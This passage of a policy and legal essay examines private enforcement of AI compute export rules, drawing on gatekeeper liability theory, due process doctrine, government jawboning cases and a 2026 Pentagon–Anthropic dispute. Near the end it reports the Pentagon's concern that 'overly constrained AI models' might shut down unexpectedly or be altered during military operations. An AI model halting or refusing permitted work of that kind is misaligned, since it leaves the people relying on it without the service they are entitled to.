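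But a decentralized system is easier to evade. A developer can split a training run among several providers so that each sees only a small job. Bank customers split their transactions in the same way when US law required banks to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Both of Heim's papers with Egan therefore recommend that compute providers share information about customers. Egan and Heim recognized that competitors who shared this information might break antitrust law, and asked the government for guidance.

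If providers shared their suspicions, a customer flagged by one provider would probably have trouble with the others too. Common standards would have a similar effect, since providers that apply the same test will tend to make the same mistakes. Enforcement would still be spread across separate companies, but their decisions would be much less independent.

The description fits chip makers poorly in any case, since one supplier's conditions can bind every provider that buys from it.

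### When the law should hold a third party liable

Legal scholars had a theory of this kind of enforcement long before there were rules on AI compute. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should punish someone for failing to prevent another person's misconduct. The main examples were lawyers and accountants, whose help a dishonest client may need to commit fraud. They are gatekeepers because they can disrupt the fraud by refusing to cooperate.

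Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought such liability made sense:

1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties against the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
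4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Whether penalties deter a customer depends largely on where it is. If a neocloud in Osaka rents chips to a front for a Chinese military laboratory, US authorities have little hope of punishing the laboratory, which is a good reason to make the neocloud responsible for enforcing the rules. The same reasoning applies to a chip maker whose products reach smugglers through shell companies. The case is weaker for a hyperscaler with a customer in California, because the government can fine that customer directly.

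The misconduct also has to be serious. Zittrain distinguishes acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that are wrong only because the law forbids them. A Shenzhen carmaker that trains a driving model without a licence seems to commit the second kind, which makes it harder to justify penalizing someone else for it. A supporter of enforcement could reply that the same chips might train a military model the next month.

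Lawmakers have been too optimistic before about companies' incentives to police their users. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) describes how courts and legislatures speculated that online platforms had enough market incentive to police bad actors, and left them almost entirely free of liability. A neocloud earns nothing from an idle chip, so it has little commercial reason to refuse a paying customer, and a chip maker loses a sale when it refuses a buyer. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for customer lists, but under the threat of export penalties, so this is weak evidence of what it would do without that threat.

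Hyperscalers have more to lose from a scandal, and several had made public commitments on AI safety by 2023. They may need less legal pressure to refuse an unfamiliar customer who is obviously dangerous, but more when the customer is an AI developer they have invested in.

A legal duty may also achieve little if nobody enforces it. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Egan and Heim report that filings rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also became more evasive.

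Chip makers come closest to meeting the third condition, at least in that their customers have few alternatives. Very few companies sell the most advanced chips, whereas a renter refused by one hyperscaler can try another or one of the more numerous neoclouds. But chip makers often do not know who ends up using their chips.

A hyperscaler can see its users and cut them off, though only from its own machines. A neocloud has the same technical control but may be less willing to use it. If one tenant pays for half of a neocloud's chips, refusing that tenant could put the neocloud out of business. Reliable enforcement also depends on how accurately a company identifies violators, and Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

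Egan and Heim expected costs to stay low because their threshold would have covered only a handful of models. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, and even a thorough background check adds little to a contract of that size. The remote access rule applies at 758 H100s, while Heim and colleagues had in mind customers with tens of thousands of chips. Companies must therefore check many more customers, often for much smaller contracts, which weakens the original argument about cost.

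A hyperscaler can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of accounts, but a neocloud with 20 customers cannot. A single investigation into a foreign company's owners could consume much of the neocloud's profit from a short rental. A chip maker can afford investigators, but they have to trace the user through a server maker, a distributor and a neocloud. It is cheaper for the chip maker to have the neocloud provide the information, but this shifts the cost to the company least able to bear it.

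Kraakman also took into account harm to innocent third parties. This harm is probably greatest when a chip maker enforces the rules, since refusing to supply a neocloud affects all of its tenants.

The chip maker therefore has the most leverage but knows little about the users, while the compute provider knows more about them but is easier to replace. This is a reason to give duties to both, as US law now does.

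### Checking and punishing

Checking a customer's identity, as banks do, is different from punishing the customer. A critic could therefore accept the comparison with banking and agree that cloud companies should check their customers, but still object to letting them cut customers off. Much of the evidence that companies are well placed to enforce the rules, such as their billing records, supports only having them do the checks.

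Kraakman drew a related distinction. In Zittrain's summary, a whistleblower tells the authorities about possible misconduct, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone closely monitors a client's behavior over a long relationship. A company acts as a whistleblower when it reports a suspicious renter and as a bouncer when it refuses to supply a customer.

Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how private companies reserve the right to inspect their business partners and must then pressure or punish those who break the rules. Van Loo considers this promising for regulators with few resources, but warns that poor design will create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

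Supporters can answer that companies should check for violations and the government should decide how to respond. Heim and colleagues wanted to keep verification and enforcement distinct, and noted that a provider could report a violation without restricting the customer's access. Under Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, officials could direct a provider to pause or stop serving a customer. Corporate lawyers have discussed a similar approach. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, examines a proposal for gatekeepers to report to a designated regulator early, before they are sure of any wrongdoing. The regulator can then bring in more expertise, and the gatekeeper has less to gain from ignoring possible wrongdoing.

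This answer works for a system of reports and government orders, but the remote access rule can require a licence. Suppose the startup that moved its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore rents 1,000 H100s from the Osaka neocloud. If the neocloud only had to report, it could tell officials about its doubts and keep serving the startup until they replied. Under the remote access rule, it needs a licence if the move was not real, even if it has filed a report.

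One argument for the rule is that headquarters and chip counts are fairly simple for a neocloud to check. It does not have to decide whether a customer is dangerous. The exception for recommender systems is harder to apply, because the neocloud has to know what the customer is doing with the chips.

Separating checks from decisions also doesn't help when a provider refuses service under its own policies. When a provider enforces safety rules in its terms of service, as Heim and colleagues encouraged, it both writes the rules and decides whether a customer broke them, and it can cut off the customer's access without an official's approval.

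## The case that it gives a few firms coercive power without due process

Critics of private enforcement object that one company can write a rule, investigate a customer, decide that the customer broke the rule and cut off its computing power, while the customer has only a contract to rely on. They may well agree that Chinese military laboratories should not rent AI chips, but they are concerned about who decides that a customer is a front for one, on what evidence, and whether the customer can answer the charge.

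A hypothetical drug-design start-up in Denver rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days in an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia. Three investment funds each own 20% of the start-up. On day 40 of its training run, a compliance officer at the provider notices that the funds share a director who once worked for a technology group in Shenzhen. If that group controls all three funds, the start-up has a Chinese parent and is renting nearly 32 million TPP without a licence, above the threshold of 12 million. The provider suspends the account that afternoon and sends an email citing "compliance reasons".

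### One company in every role

Export law refers to a "high probability" without giving a number, so the provider's lawyers had to write that part of the rule themselves by choosing a threshold for suspicion. Their colleagues then investigated the funds, judged the findings and imposed the penalty, and nobody outside the company had to agree. A chip maker can go further and add conditions that no law contains, as Nvidia reportedly did when it capped its partners' Chinese business.

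Government agencies also combine some of these roles, but an outsider can usually review their decisions. In the 1970s, an American worker who lost disability benefits could take the dispute from a state agency to the Social Security Administration, then to an administrative law judge and finally to a federal court. The Denver start-up, by contrast, can write to the provider's support desk or sue for breach of contract.

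Recent critics of the big technology companies argue that a refusal by one of them matters more than a refusal by an ordinary shop. Teachout (2025), a law professor, wrote in The Nation, "A functioning democracy cannot depend on Microsoft's goodwill." The entrepreneurs Liberman and Liberman (2026) argue in *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI* that power over AI is concentrating at a deeper layer than power over social media did. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a Vanderbilt University paper, notes that a hyperscaler's parent company may also compete with its cloud customers or invest in them, and Ramzanali (2025) describes similar ties between Nvidia and the AI companies it supplies. If the Denver start-up's provider also develops drug-design models, suspending the start-up delays a competitor.

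These writers are mainly concerned with competition. The argument about missing procedure comes from constitutional law and from older disputes over online speech.

Critics can defend using a word as strong as "coercive" for a company that only stops selling in two ways. When a small neocloud drops a customer because it fears a federal penalty, it passes on the government's coercion, even if it has no market power. A dominant chip maker can coerce buyers without a government order, because they can't get comparable chips elsewhere and so have to comply with its policy. A law that limits what officials may demand of companies would help in the neocloud's case but not in the chip maker's.

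### The state action doctrine

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to the states. Due process means fair procedure, with notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an impartial decision-maker. Justice Powell (1976) described due process in *Mathews v. Eldridge* as a constraint on "governmental decisions".

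Under the state action doctrine, these guarantees normally do not cover a private company's decisions. Courts treat a company as a state actor only in a few circumstances, such as when it performs a function that traditionally only governments performed, when the government compels the action, or when the two act jointly. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) to a private nonprofit that ran New York's public access television channels. According to Justia's summary of the case, a government licence, contract or monopoly does not make a private body a state actor, nor does extensive regulation automatically do so.

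A customer's right to due process can depend on whether the supplier is public or private. Metropolitan Edison, a private utility in Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's power in October 1971, claiming that she had not paid. Jackson argued that the company owed her notice, a hearing and a chance to pay first. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled against her, 6 to 3, because the company was private, even though it was heavily regulated and had a partial monopoly.

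The city of Memphis owned the utility that served Willie and Mary Craft. The Crafts had bought a house with two sets of meters, and for about a year they received two bills. The utility cut them off five times. Mary Craft missed work to visit its offices, but nobody could explain the double billing. In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill and let them put their case to an employee with the power to correct mistakes.

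The Denver start-up's provider is a private company, like Metropolitan Edison. The start-up could argue that the government compelled the suspension. But the remote access rule did not name the start-up. It set penalties for knowingly serving a certain kind of company and left the provider to judge whether the start-up was one, so a court might well find that any mistake was the provider's own. A customer cut off under the provider's own terms of service cannot argue government compulsion at all. Constitutional protection is therefore weakest where the provider has the most discretion, which is also where a customer has the most reason to want a hearing.

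Even a customer that proved state action would have to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. The Crafts could show this because Tennessee law let a utility end service only for cause. If a cloud provider may end a contract at will, the customer probably has no protected interest in keeping the service. The remote access rule also mainly affects foreign companies operating outside the United States, which generally have no constitutional rights.

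Some lawyers think the Supreme Court draws the line between private and government action in the wrong place. An article from the American Constitution Society criticizes *Halleck* as part of a tendency to put property interests ahead of speech.

### Balkin on control through intermediaries

The best-known account of what happens when governments enforce rules through private companies concerns speech. *Old School/New School Speech Regulation* (2014), by the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, contrasts the old method of punishing the speaker with the newer one of pressuring a company the speaker depends on, such as a search engine, a web host or a payment service. Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) describes governments, infrastructure companies and speakers as the corners of a triangle. Governments and companies both regulate speakers, but US doctrine assumes that only governments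 do, a problem Balkin took up again in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2025).

Much of the argument is about incentives. Suppose a government tells a web host to block certain users or pay a fine. Unlike a newspaper defending its own reporter, the host has little reason to defend a stranger. Losing one user costs it almost nothing, and repeated fines could ruin it. It therefore blocks more than the law requires, which lawyers call collateral censorship.

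The same calculation applies to the Denver start-up. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, it pays $120,000 a day, or $10.8 million over 90 days. If the provider keeps a fifth of that as profit, the last 50 days are worth $1.2 million to it. Suppose the fine for serving a front would be twice the value of the contract, or $21.6 million. The provider then does better to suspend the account whenever it thinks the chance of a fine is above about 6%:

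$1.2 million ÷ $21.6 million ≈ 0.056

The harm to the start-up is not part of this calculation.

Balkin also compares blocking by companies with the licensing of printing presses in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. A printer could not publish until an official gave permission, and the official lost nothing by being slow. A blocked internet user likewise has to wait for a company employee to act, even though no court has decided that the speech was illegal.

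Some governments have given companies a formal role in enforcement. In the European Union, a person who wants an embarrassing article removed from search results first applies to Google, and can go to court if Google refuses. Germany's 2017 social media law, NetzDG, gave companies 24 hours after a complaint to remove plainly illegal posts, and penalized those that failed to comply. Balkin objects that such laws make a private bureaucracy "prosecutor, judge, jury, and executioner".

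This power also tends to grow. Once a company has built tools to monitor its users, it can no longer tell a government that monitoring is impossible. The government then asks for more monitoring, and the company improves its tools to comply.

Balkin proposes different duties for different businesses rather than having courts hold companies to the First Amendment, which would stop social media sites from removing abuse. Web hosts such as Amazon Web Services should not discriminate by content, and payment services should accept every lawful business. Social media companies may choose what to show, but they should explain a removal and hear the user's side beforehand, or soon afterwards if that is impractical.

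### The infrastructure-neutrality argument

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has campaigned for a similar principle. In a statement titled *Protect the Stack*, EFF and an international coalition of 56 organizations called on infrastructure companies not to police content, except in rare cases. The "stack" is the layers of services that keep a website running.

One reason is that these companies can rarely act precisely. Twitter can block a single post, but Amazon Web Services can only deny service to a whole site or account. Many infrastructure companies also have no direct relationship with the people they affect, so they can't easily warn those people or hear their appeals.

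The signatories also fear that a company that has refused one customer will face demands to refuse others. After Cloudflare, which protects websites against attacks, dropped a neo-Nazi site, it reported a sharp rise in requests from authoritarian governments to do the same to human rights organizations. Companies can also change their minds quickly. According to EFF, Cloudflare later refused to drop KiwiFarms, a forum that critics wanted offline, and then dropped it 48 hours later.

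EFF applies the principle to a company that helps run the internet only if the company's refusal would leave the customer with little or no recourse. Whether it would can change over time and may depend on the customer's resources. By that test, the only supplier of a chip that everyone needs is infrastructure, but a neocloud with dozens of competitors is not.

### What carries over from speech to compute

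Collateral censorship is also a risk in cloud computing, but the risk is uneven. A hyperscaler can drop a small customer as easily as a social media site can drop one user, while a neocloud that depends on one large tenant has an incentive to keep that tenant. Small and unfamiliar customers are therefore the most likely to suffer from excessive caution.

The worry about growing demands also applies here. A government that wants to restrict another group of customers could ask Nvidia for the customer lists it reportedly collects from neoclouds, and Nvidia could hardly claim to have no way of identifying them.

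The complaint about missing notice applies more to chip makers than to cloud companies. A cloud company has a contract with its customer and knows where to send an explanation. A chip maker that refuses to supply a neocloud has no dealings with the neocloud's customers, who may never learn why the capacity they wanted was unavailable.

The argument for neutrality toward content applies less well. The remote access rule depends mostly on where a customer is headquartered and how much compute it uses, not on the views it expresses. US courts are especially suspicious of restraints on speech, but that may not help the start-up, because training a drug-design model is very different from publishing a political opinion. The argument is stronger against a provider that bans lawful uses of its chips because it disapproves of them.

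Even a neutral company need not serve customers who break the law. Balkin would let payment services turn away illegal businesses, and a proven front for the Shenzhen group would be in much the same position. The dispute over the start-up is about whether there is proof that it is such a front.

Compute differs from speech in two other ways, one of which makes hearings easier to provide while the other makes delay riskier. Social media companies make too many decisions to hold a hearing for each, but even a large provider has few customers with thousands of chips, so it can hear from them. However, a website can later correct a mistaken decision to remove a post or leave it up, whereas nobody can reliably recall a model once a provider has wrongly let a military laboratory finish training it.

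Lawmakers would probably find it easier to impose fair procedure on compute providers than on social media companies. Balkin (2023), in *Free Speech Versus the First Amendment*, expects digital companies to use their own free speech rights to resist regulation, including laws meant to protect users. Renting out chips does not involve editing or publishing, so a compute provider has a weak free speech claim.

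### The start-up and the *Mathews* test

When due process does apply, US courts decide how much procedure is enough by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure, together with the likely value of more safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 2 against George Eldridge, who had lost his disability benefits and argued that the government owed him a full hearing before the payments stopped.

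Although the test does not bind the Denver start-up's provider, it shows what the start-up could expect if an agency had suspended it or if the law held providers to the same standard.

The start-up could lose the $4.8 million it has spent on 40 days of training. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so the start-up could resume later if it can reach those copies, but the provider may have locked them along with the account. If the contract charges for reserved chips whether or not they run, each idle day costs another $120,000. Eldridge would have received back payments if he had won his appeal. The start-up cannot recover a lost month, though a contract might provide compensation.

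Still, the Supreme Court has reserved its strongest protection for people in greater need than investors in a drug-design company. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because recipients lived on the very margin of subsistence, according to the opinion reprinted by FindLaw.

The risk of error looks high. Eldridge's case depended largely on medical reports, which the Court considered reliable. The evidence against the start-up is one shared director and an old job, and professional directors often sit on the boards of many unrelated funds. The start-up could answer with the funds' partnership agreements and lists of investors, which the provider has never seen. Exchanging documents would probably settle most such cases without witnesses, but it would work less well if the provider suspected the director of lying.

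Suppose providers flag 100 customers of this size on similar evidence, and 40 of them are fronts. A wrongful suspension lasts 30 days and costs the customer $3.6 million. A three-day exchange of documents clears 45 of the 60 innocent customers and, to keep the example simple, none of the fronts.

| Procedure | Cost to innocent customers | Extra chip time for fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend, with no chance to answer | $216 million | None |
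| Suspend, then hear the customer within three days | $70.2 million | None |
| Hear the customer for three days, then decide | $54 million | Three days for each of 40 customers |

A prompt hearing after the suspension avoids about two thirds of the harm to innocent customers without giving the fronts any more chip time. Holding the hearing before the suspension saves innocent customers another $16.2 million but lets the fronts keep computing in the meantime. In practice, either kind of hearing would also clear some fronts by mistake, which weakens the case for both. The Court in *Mathews* did not calculate in this way, and different assumptions would change the totals.

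The public interest in acting quickly depends on how far the training run has progressed. On day 40, three more days would give a front company about 3% of its run, while on day 87 they would let it finish. The provider could reduce the danger by blocking downloads of the model while the chips kept running, but it might still be breaking the law, because the remote access rule restricts the supply of compute itself. The administrative cost, a few days of a lawyer's time, is small next to a $10.8 million contract.

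On these facts, the test favors letting the provider suspend first. It also favors giving the start-up the reasons at once, preserving its saved work, and having someone who can reverse the decision hear its answer within days. These protections are less than a trial but far more than the email the start-up received. Eldridge, who lost, had received reasons and a summary of the evidence before his payments stopped. He was free to inspect his file, and he replied in writing. He then did not seek a review by the state agency, which could have led to a full hearing and finally to court.

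A lawsuit afterwards would be a poor substitute. The Court thought so in the Crafts' case, partly because an electricity bill is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. The start-up could afford a lawyer, but it might run out of money before a judge ruled.

### Replies from supporters

Supporters of private enforcement answer that businesses may choose their customers. A landlord can decline a tenant without holding a hearing, and a cloud company suspicious of three investment funds should be free to do the same. This reply depends on the choice being the company's own. If the provider dropped the start-up only because it was threatened with a fine, the decision is partly the government's, and freedom of contract is a weak defense of it. Legislators can also limit this freedom, as Tennessee did when it required its utilities to serve everyone in their area unless they had good cause to refuse.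 Whether compute deserves similar treatment depends on how badly customers need it and how easily they can replace it.

Contracts can also promise the procedure that the Constitution does not. A customer could negotiate for written reasons, five days to respond, access to its saved models and a quick decision by an outside arbitrator. An AI developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars might get all of this, while a start-up will probably have to accept the standard terms. No contract can require a provider to serve a customer unlawfully, so these promises are useful mainly while the facts are in doubt. They also bind only the parties, and a cloud customer usually has no contract with the company that made the chips. Even a clear promise needs someone to enforce it. Jackson's constitutional claim against Metropolitan Edison failed even though the company's agreement with its state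 regulator allowed it to cut off customers for nonpayment only after reasonable notice (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*).

The most practical reply is that the start-up can switch providers. If it can copy its saved model and find 2,000 available chips the next day, it has little need for a hearing. How often customers can do this is disputed. In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure are gatekeepers under EU competition rules, and ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* replied that the Commission was confusing gatekeeping with size. Even if there are many providers, the start-up needs one that will reach a different conclusion, and a provider that runs the same ownership check will find the same director. *Protect the Stack* also points out that switching does not help when every provider is under pressure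 to refuse the same customer.

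## The case that governments should enforce the rules themselves

Some critics think officials should turn customers away themselves instead of leaving it to companies. Civil libertarians argue that the state uses companies to do what it could not lawfully do directly, and that companies obey too readily. Cloud companies object for different reasons. They say the work costs too much and drives customers to foreign rivals, and they mostly want the government to ask less of them.

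### Threats to a go-between

Suppose a Commerce Department official phones a chip maker and says the department would prefer that it stop selling chips to a certain neocloud. No rule forbids the sale, but the chip maker has licence applications pending at the same department, so it cancels the neocloud's order. The neocloud has little hope of a constitutional claim against the chip maker, because the chip maker is a private company, but it may have a better chance if it sues the official.

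The leading case on such pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from obscene reading. The commission could not ban a book, so it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it recommended prosecutions to the attorney general. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done in response. One wholesaler stopped taking orders for the listed books and returned its unsold copies. The Supreme Court ruled against the commission, reasoning that few people will ignore a veiled threat from a public officer. It also objected that publishers got no notice or hearing before the commission listed their books.

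Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, used similar pressure in 2015 against Backpage, a classified ads site that carried many ads for prostitution. He had earlier sued Craigslist over such ads and lost. This time he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official letterhead, demanding that they stop handling payments for Backpage and mentioning money laundering law. Both companies dropped the site within days. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court sided with Backpage. Judge Richard Posner wrote that Dart was free to denounce the site as a citizen but could not use the power of his office to threaten the companies Backpage depended on.

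Federal prosecutors acted against the site directly in 2018, when they seized it and charged seven people connected with it. This came almost three years after the sheriff's letter, but the defendants could answer the charges in court.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had privately offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's of London over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. According to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), Vullo was "free to criticize the NRA" but could not threaten companies with enforcement to punish the NRA's advocacy. The Free Speech Center traces the reasoning that officials cannot do indirectly what the Constitution bars them from doing directly to *Bantam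 Books*.

Courts still have to distinguish attempts to coerce from attempts to convince, a line described in the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024). Judges look at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. In the chip maker's case, the department's power over the company's licences would make the phone call look more like coercion, even if the caller was polite.

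The neocloud would still face two problems. These cases protect speech, and a neocloud that lost its chips because of its Chinese tenants has not suffered for its opinions. It would also have to prove that the official caused the refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts, because the platforms had their own reasons to remove the posts. A chip maker worried about penalties usually has its own reasons to refuse a customer, too. Even a customer that proves its case may get no money. According to the Standing for Freedom Center's *Supreme Court Says New York Can’t Coerce Companies to Cut Ties*, a federal appeals court held in July 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless the law was already clear.

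The remote access rule is a published regulation, so these cases provide little basis for challenging it. They are more relevant to private demands from officials, such as for stricter conditions than the rule contains. Nobody has shown that officials asked for the sellers' ban on Chinese renters.

### Operation Choke Point

The best-known American dispute over such pressure was about Operation Choke Point, which the Justice Department began in 2013 to investigate banks and payment processors that moved money for fraudulent merchants, especially online payday lenders. The department sent these companies more than 50 subpoenas. Its reasoning, which was close to Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers, was that a dishonest lender can reopen under a new name but can't collect from its victims without a bank. In January 2014, Four Oaks Bank of North Carolina paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it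 had ignored signs of fraud.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, had already published examples of merchant types associated with high-risk activity in 2011. They included payday lenders, but also sellers of guns, fireworks, tobacco and pornography. Most of these businesses are legal. The list contained no instruction to drop these merchants, but a bank that had just received a subpoena could easily read it as advice to do so. The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014.

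Republican staff on the House oversight committee concluded in 2014 that the Justice Department had set out to choke off lawful businesses, but the department's own Office of Professional Responsibility found in 2015 that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders. The FDIC's inspector general reported the same year that the FDIC had played an inconsequential part in the operation, though some bankers believed the agency wanted them to avoid the merchants on the list.

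The Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the operation was over. Payday lenders had sued the FDIC, which settled in 2019 without paying them. The FDIC acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies.

If the two internal inquiries were right, lawful merchants could lose their accounts without any official intending it. A subpoena and an old list were enough to worry a bank, and a merchant that lost its account had no government order to challenge. That supports the civil libertarians' main practical demand, that the state name its targets in an order those targets can contest. The inquiries are weaker evidence that officials deliberately use companies to evade the law.

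### Control over the center of a network

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, examines why states keep turning to a few companies. They argue that new members of global networks tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with domestic institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut an opponent out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

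The main financial example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions, which made it much harder for Iran to get paid for its oil.

Both effects have counterparts in compute. Officials could use Nvidia's reported customer lists to watch who rents advanced chips, and they already use the chokepoint through the remote access rule.

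The theory also raises a problem for people who want governments to enforce the rules themselves. American officials can't disconnect a tenant from a data center in Osaka. Without the Japanese government's help, they can only act against that tenant through a company that needs something from the United States.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US government tried to turn much of American business against one AI developer, Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree on February 24. Otherwise, the Pentagon would label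 it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress had created to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Hegseth also raised the opposite possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to provide its services.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic depends on their data centers, so the post, read literally, required them to cut Anthropic off.

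After the Pentagon ban, Google, AWS and Microsoft all assured customers that Claude would remain available outside defense projects, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Microsoft told Fortune (2026) that its lawyers had studied Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and concluded that other work with the company could continue. The lawyers had good grounds for this conclusion, since neither directive cited any legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out to contractors on March 2 in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*.

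Other companies were more nervous. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the risks of dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defense agency. Trade associations told the court that their members had ended contracts and faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance". The biggest companies read the order narrowly, while some others did more than any valid law required. The hyperscalers had large legal departments and valuable business with Anthropic, and they might not have stood by a customer worth less to them.

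On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. She called the order to contractors a "secondary boycott", and the government conceded that the order had no statutory basis. She also found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism. The government argued that a position in contract talks is not speech. Lin responded by citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about business relationships.

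The order also describes a misunderstanding that a hearing could have corrected. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after the public announcements. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Lin concluded that the company could readily have cleared this up if anyone had asked first, and that the Fifth Amendment required the government to ask because it had shown no emergency.

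On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a second label, issued under a different statute. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The panel also rejected the claim of retaliation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) had made a similar argument against Lin's decision, saying that the military faces real uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system.

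Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still ongoing in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Morse thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the September ruling leaves Anthropic excluded from military contracts, while Lin's order blocks the wider boycott.

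Civil libertarians can cite the boycott as a clear example of a government recruiting companies to punish a critic. However, the dispute began because Anthropic, a supplier, had set its own limits on a customer's lawful activities. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military decisions, a version of the complaint that private companies should not make the rules. Anthropic answered that it knew its model's weaknesses and that the Pentagon could hire another company. People who think only governments should decide how customers use AI have to explain why a supplier may not decline work it considers unsafe.

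### The cloud industry's objections

Industry Trade Associations (2026) filed a brief for Anthropic in the Washington case. Cloud companies and their associations had already resisted a more ordinary way of enlisting them as enforcers, the 2024 customer-check proposal. In their comments, they complained about the cost, the loss of privacy and the business they expected to lose abroad.

The cost objection arose because the Commerce Department proposed identity checks on every foreign account, while Egan and Heim had wanted checks only on customers near the compute threshold for a leading AI model. A hosting company with 200,000 foreign customers, most of them renting a small web server, would pay $1 million for checks at $5 each. Many hosting companies sign customers up automatically in a few minutes, so a manual check could cost more than the first month's rent.

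The privacy objection extended to Americans, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. The provider would also have to keep sensitive records that thieves might steal. European customers also worried that an American company might pass their details to the US government.

The proposal applied to American providers and their foreign resellers, so a design studio in Lyon could avoid the identity checks by renting from a French company. A criminal could do the same, or use a stolen identity with an American provider. The checks might therefore drive honest customers away from American companies without stopping many criminals.

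These companies would have paid for the checks, so their forecasts call for some caution. They also didn't all oppose the principle, since Microsoft had proposed customer checks for advanced AI in 2023. Most of these objections support a narrower rule rather than public enforcement, because an official who checked 200,000 small accounts would invade as much privacy as a company would, and at taxpayers' expense.

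The remote access rule addresses some of these objections. It exempts small accounts and applies to foreign operators, so a company from a restricted country that needs thousands of Nvidia chips cannot avoid the rule by switching from an American cloud to a French one.

### Whether officials would be fairer

Anthropic could make the Pentagon produce its memorandum and ask a judge whether the reasoning held up. Much of that power came from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets people challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. But when Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, it exempted decisions under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review. BIS also doesn't have to invite public comments before it issues a rule, though it often does.

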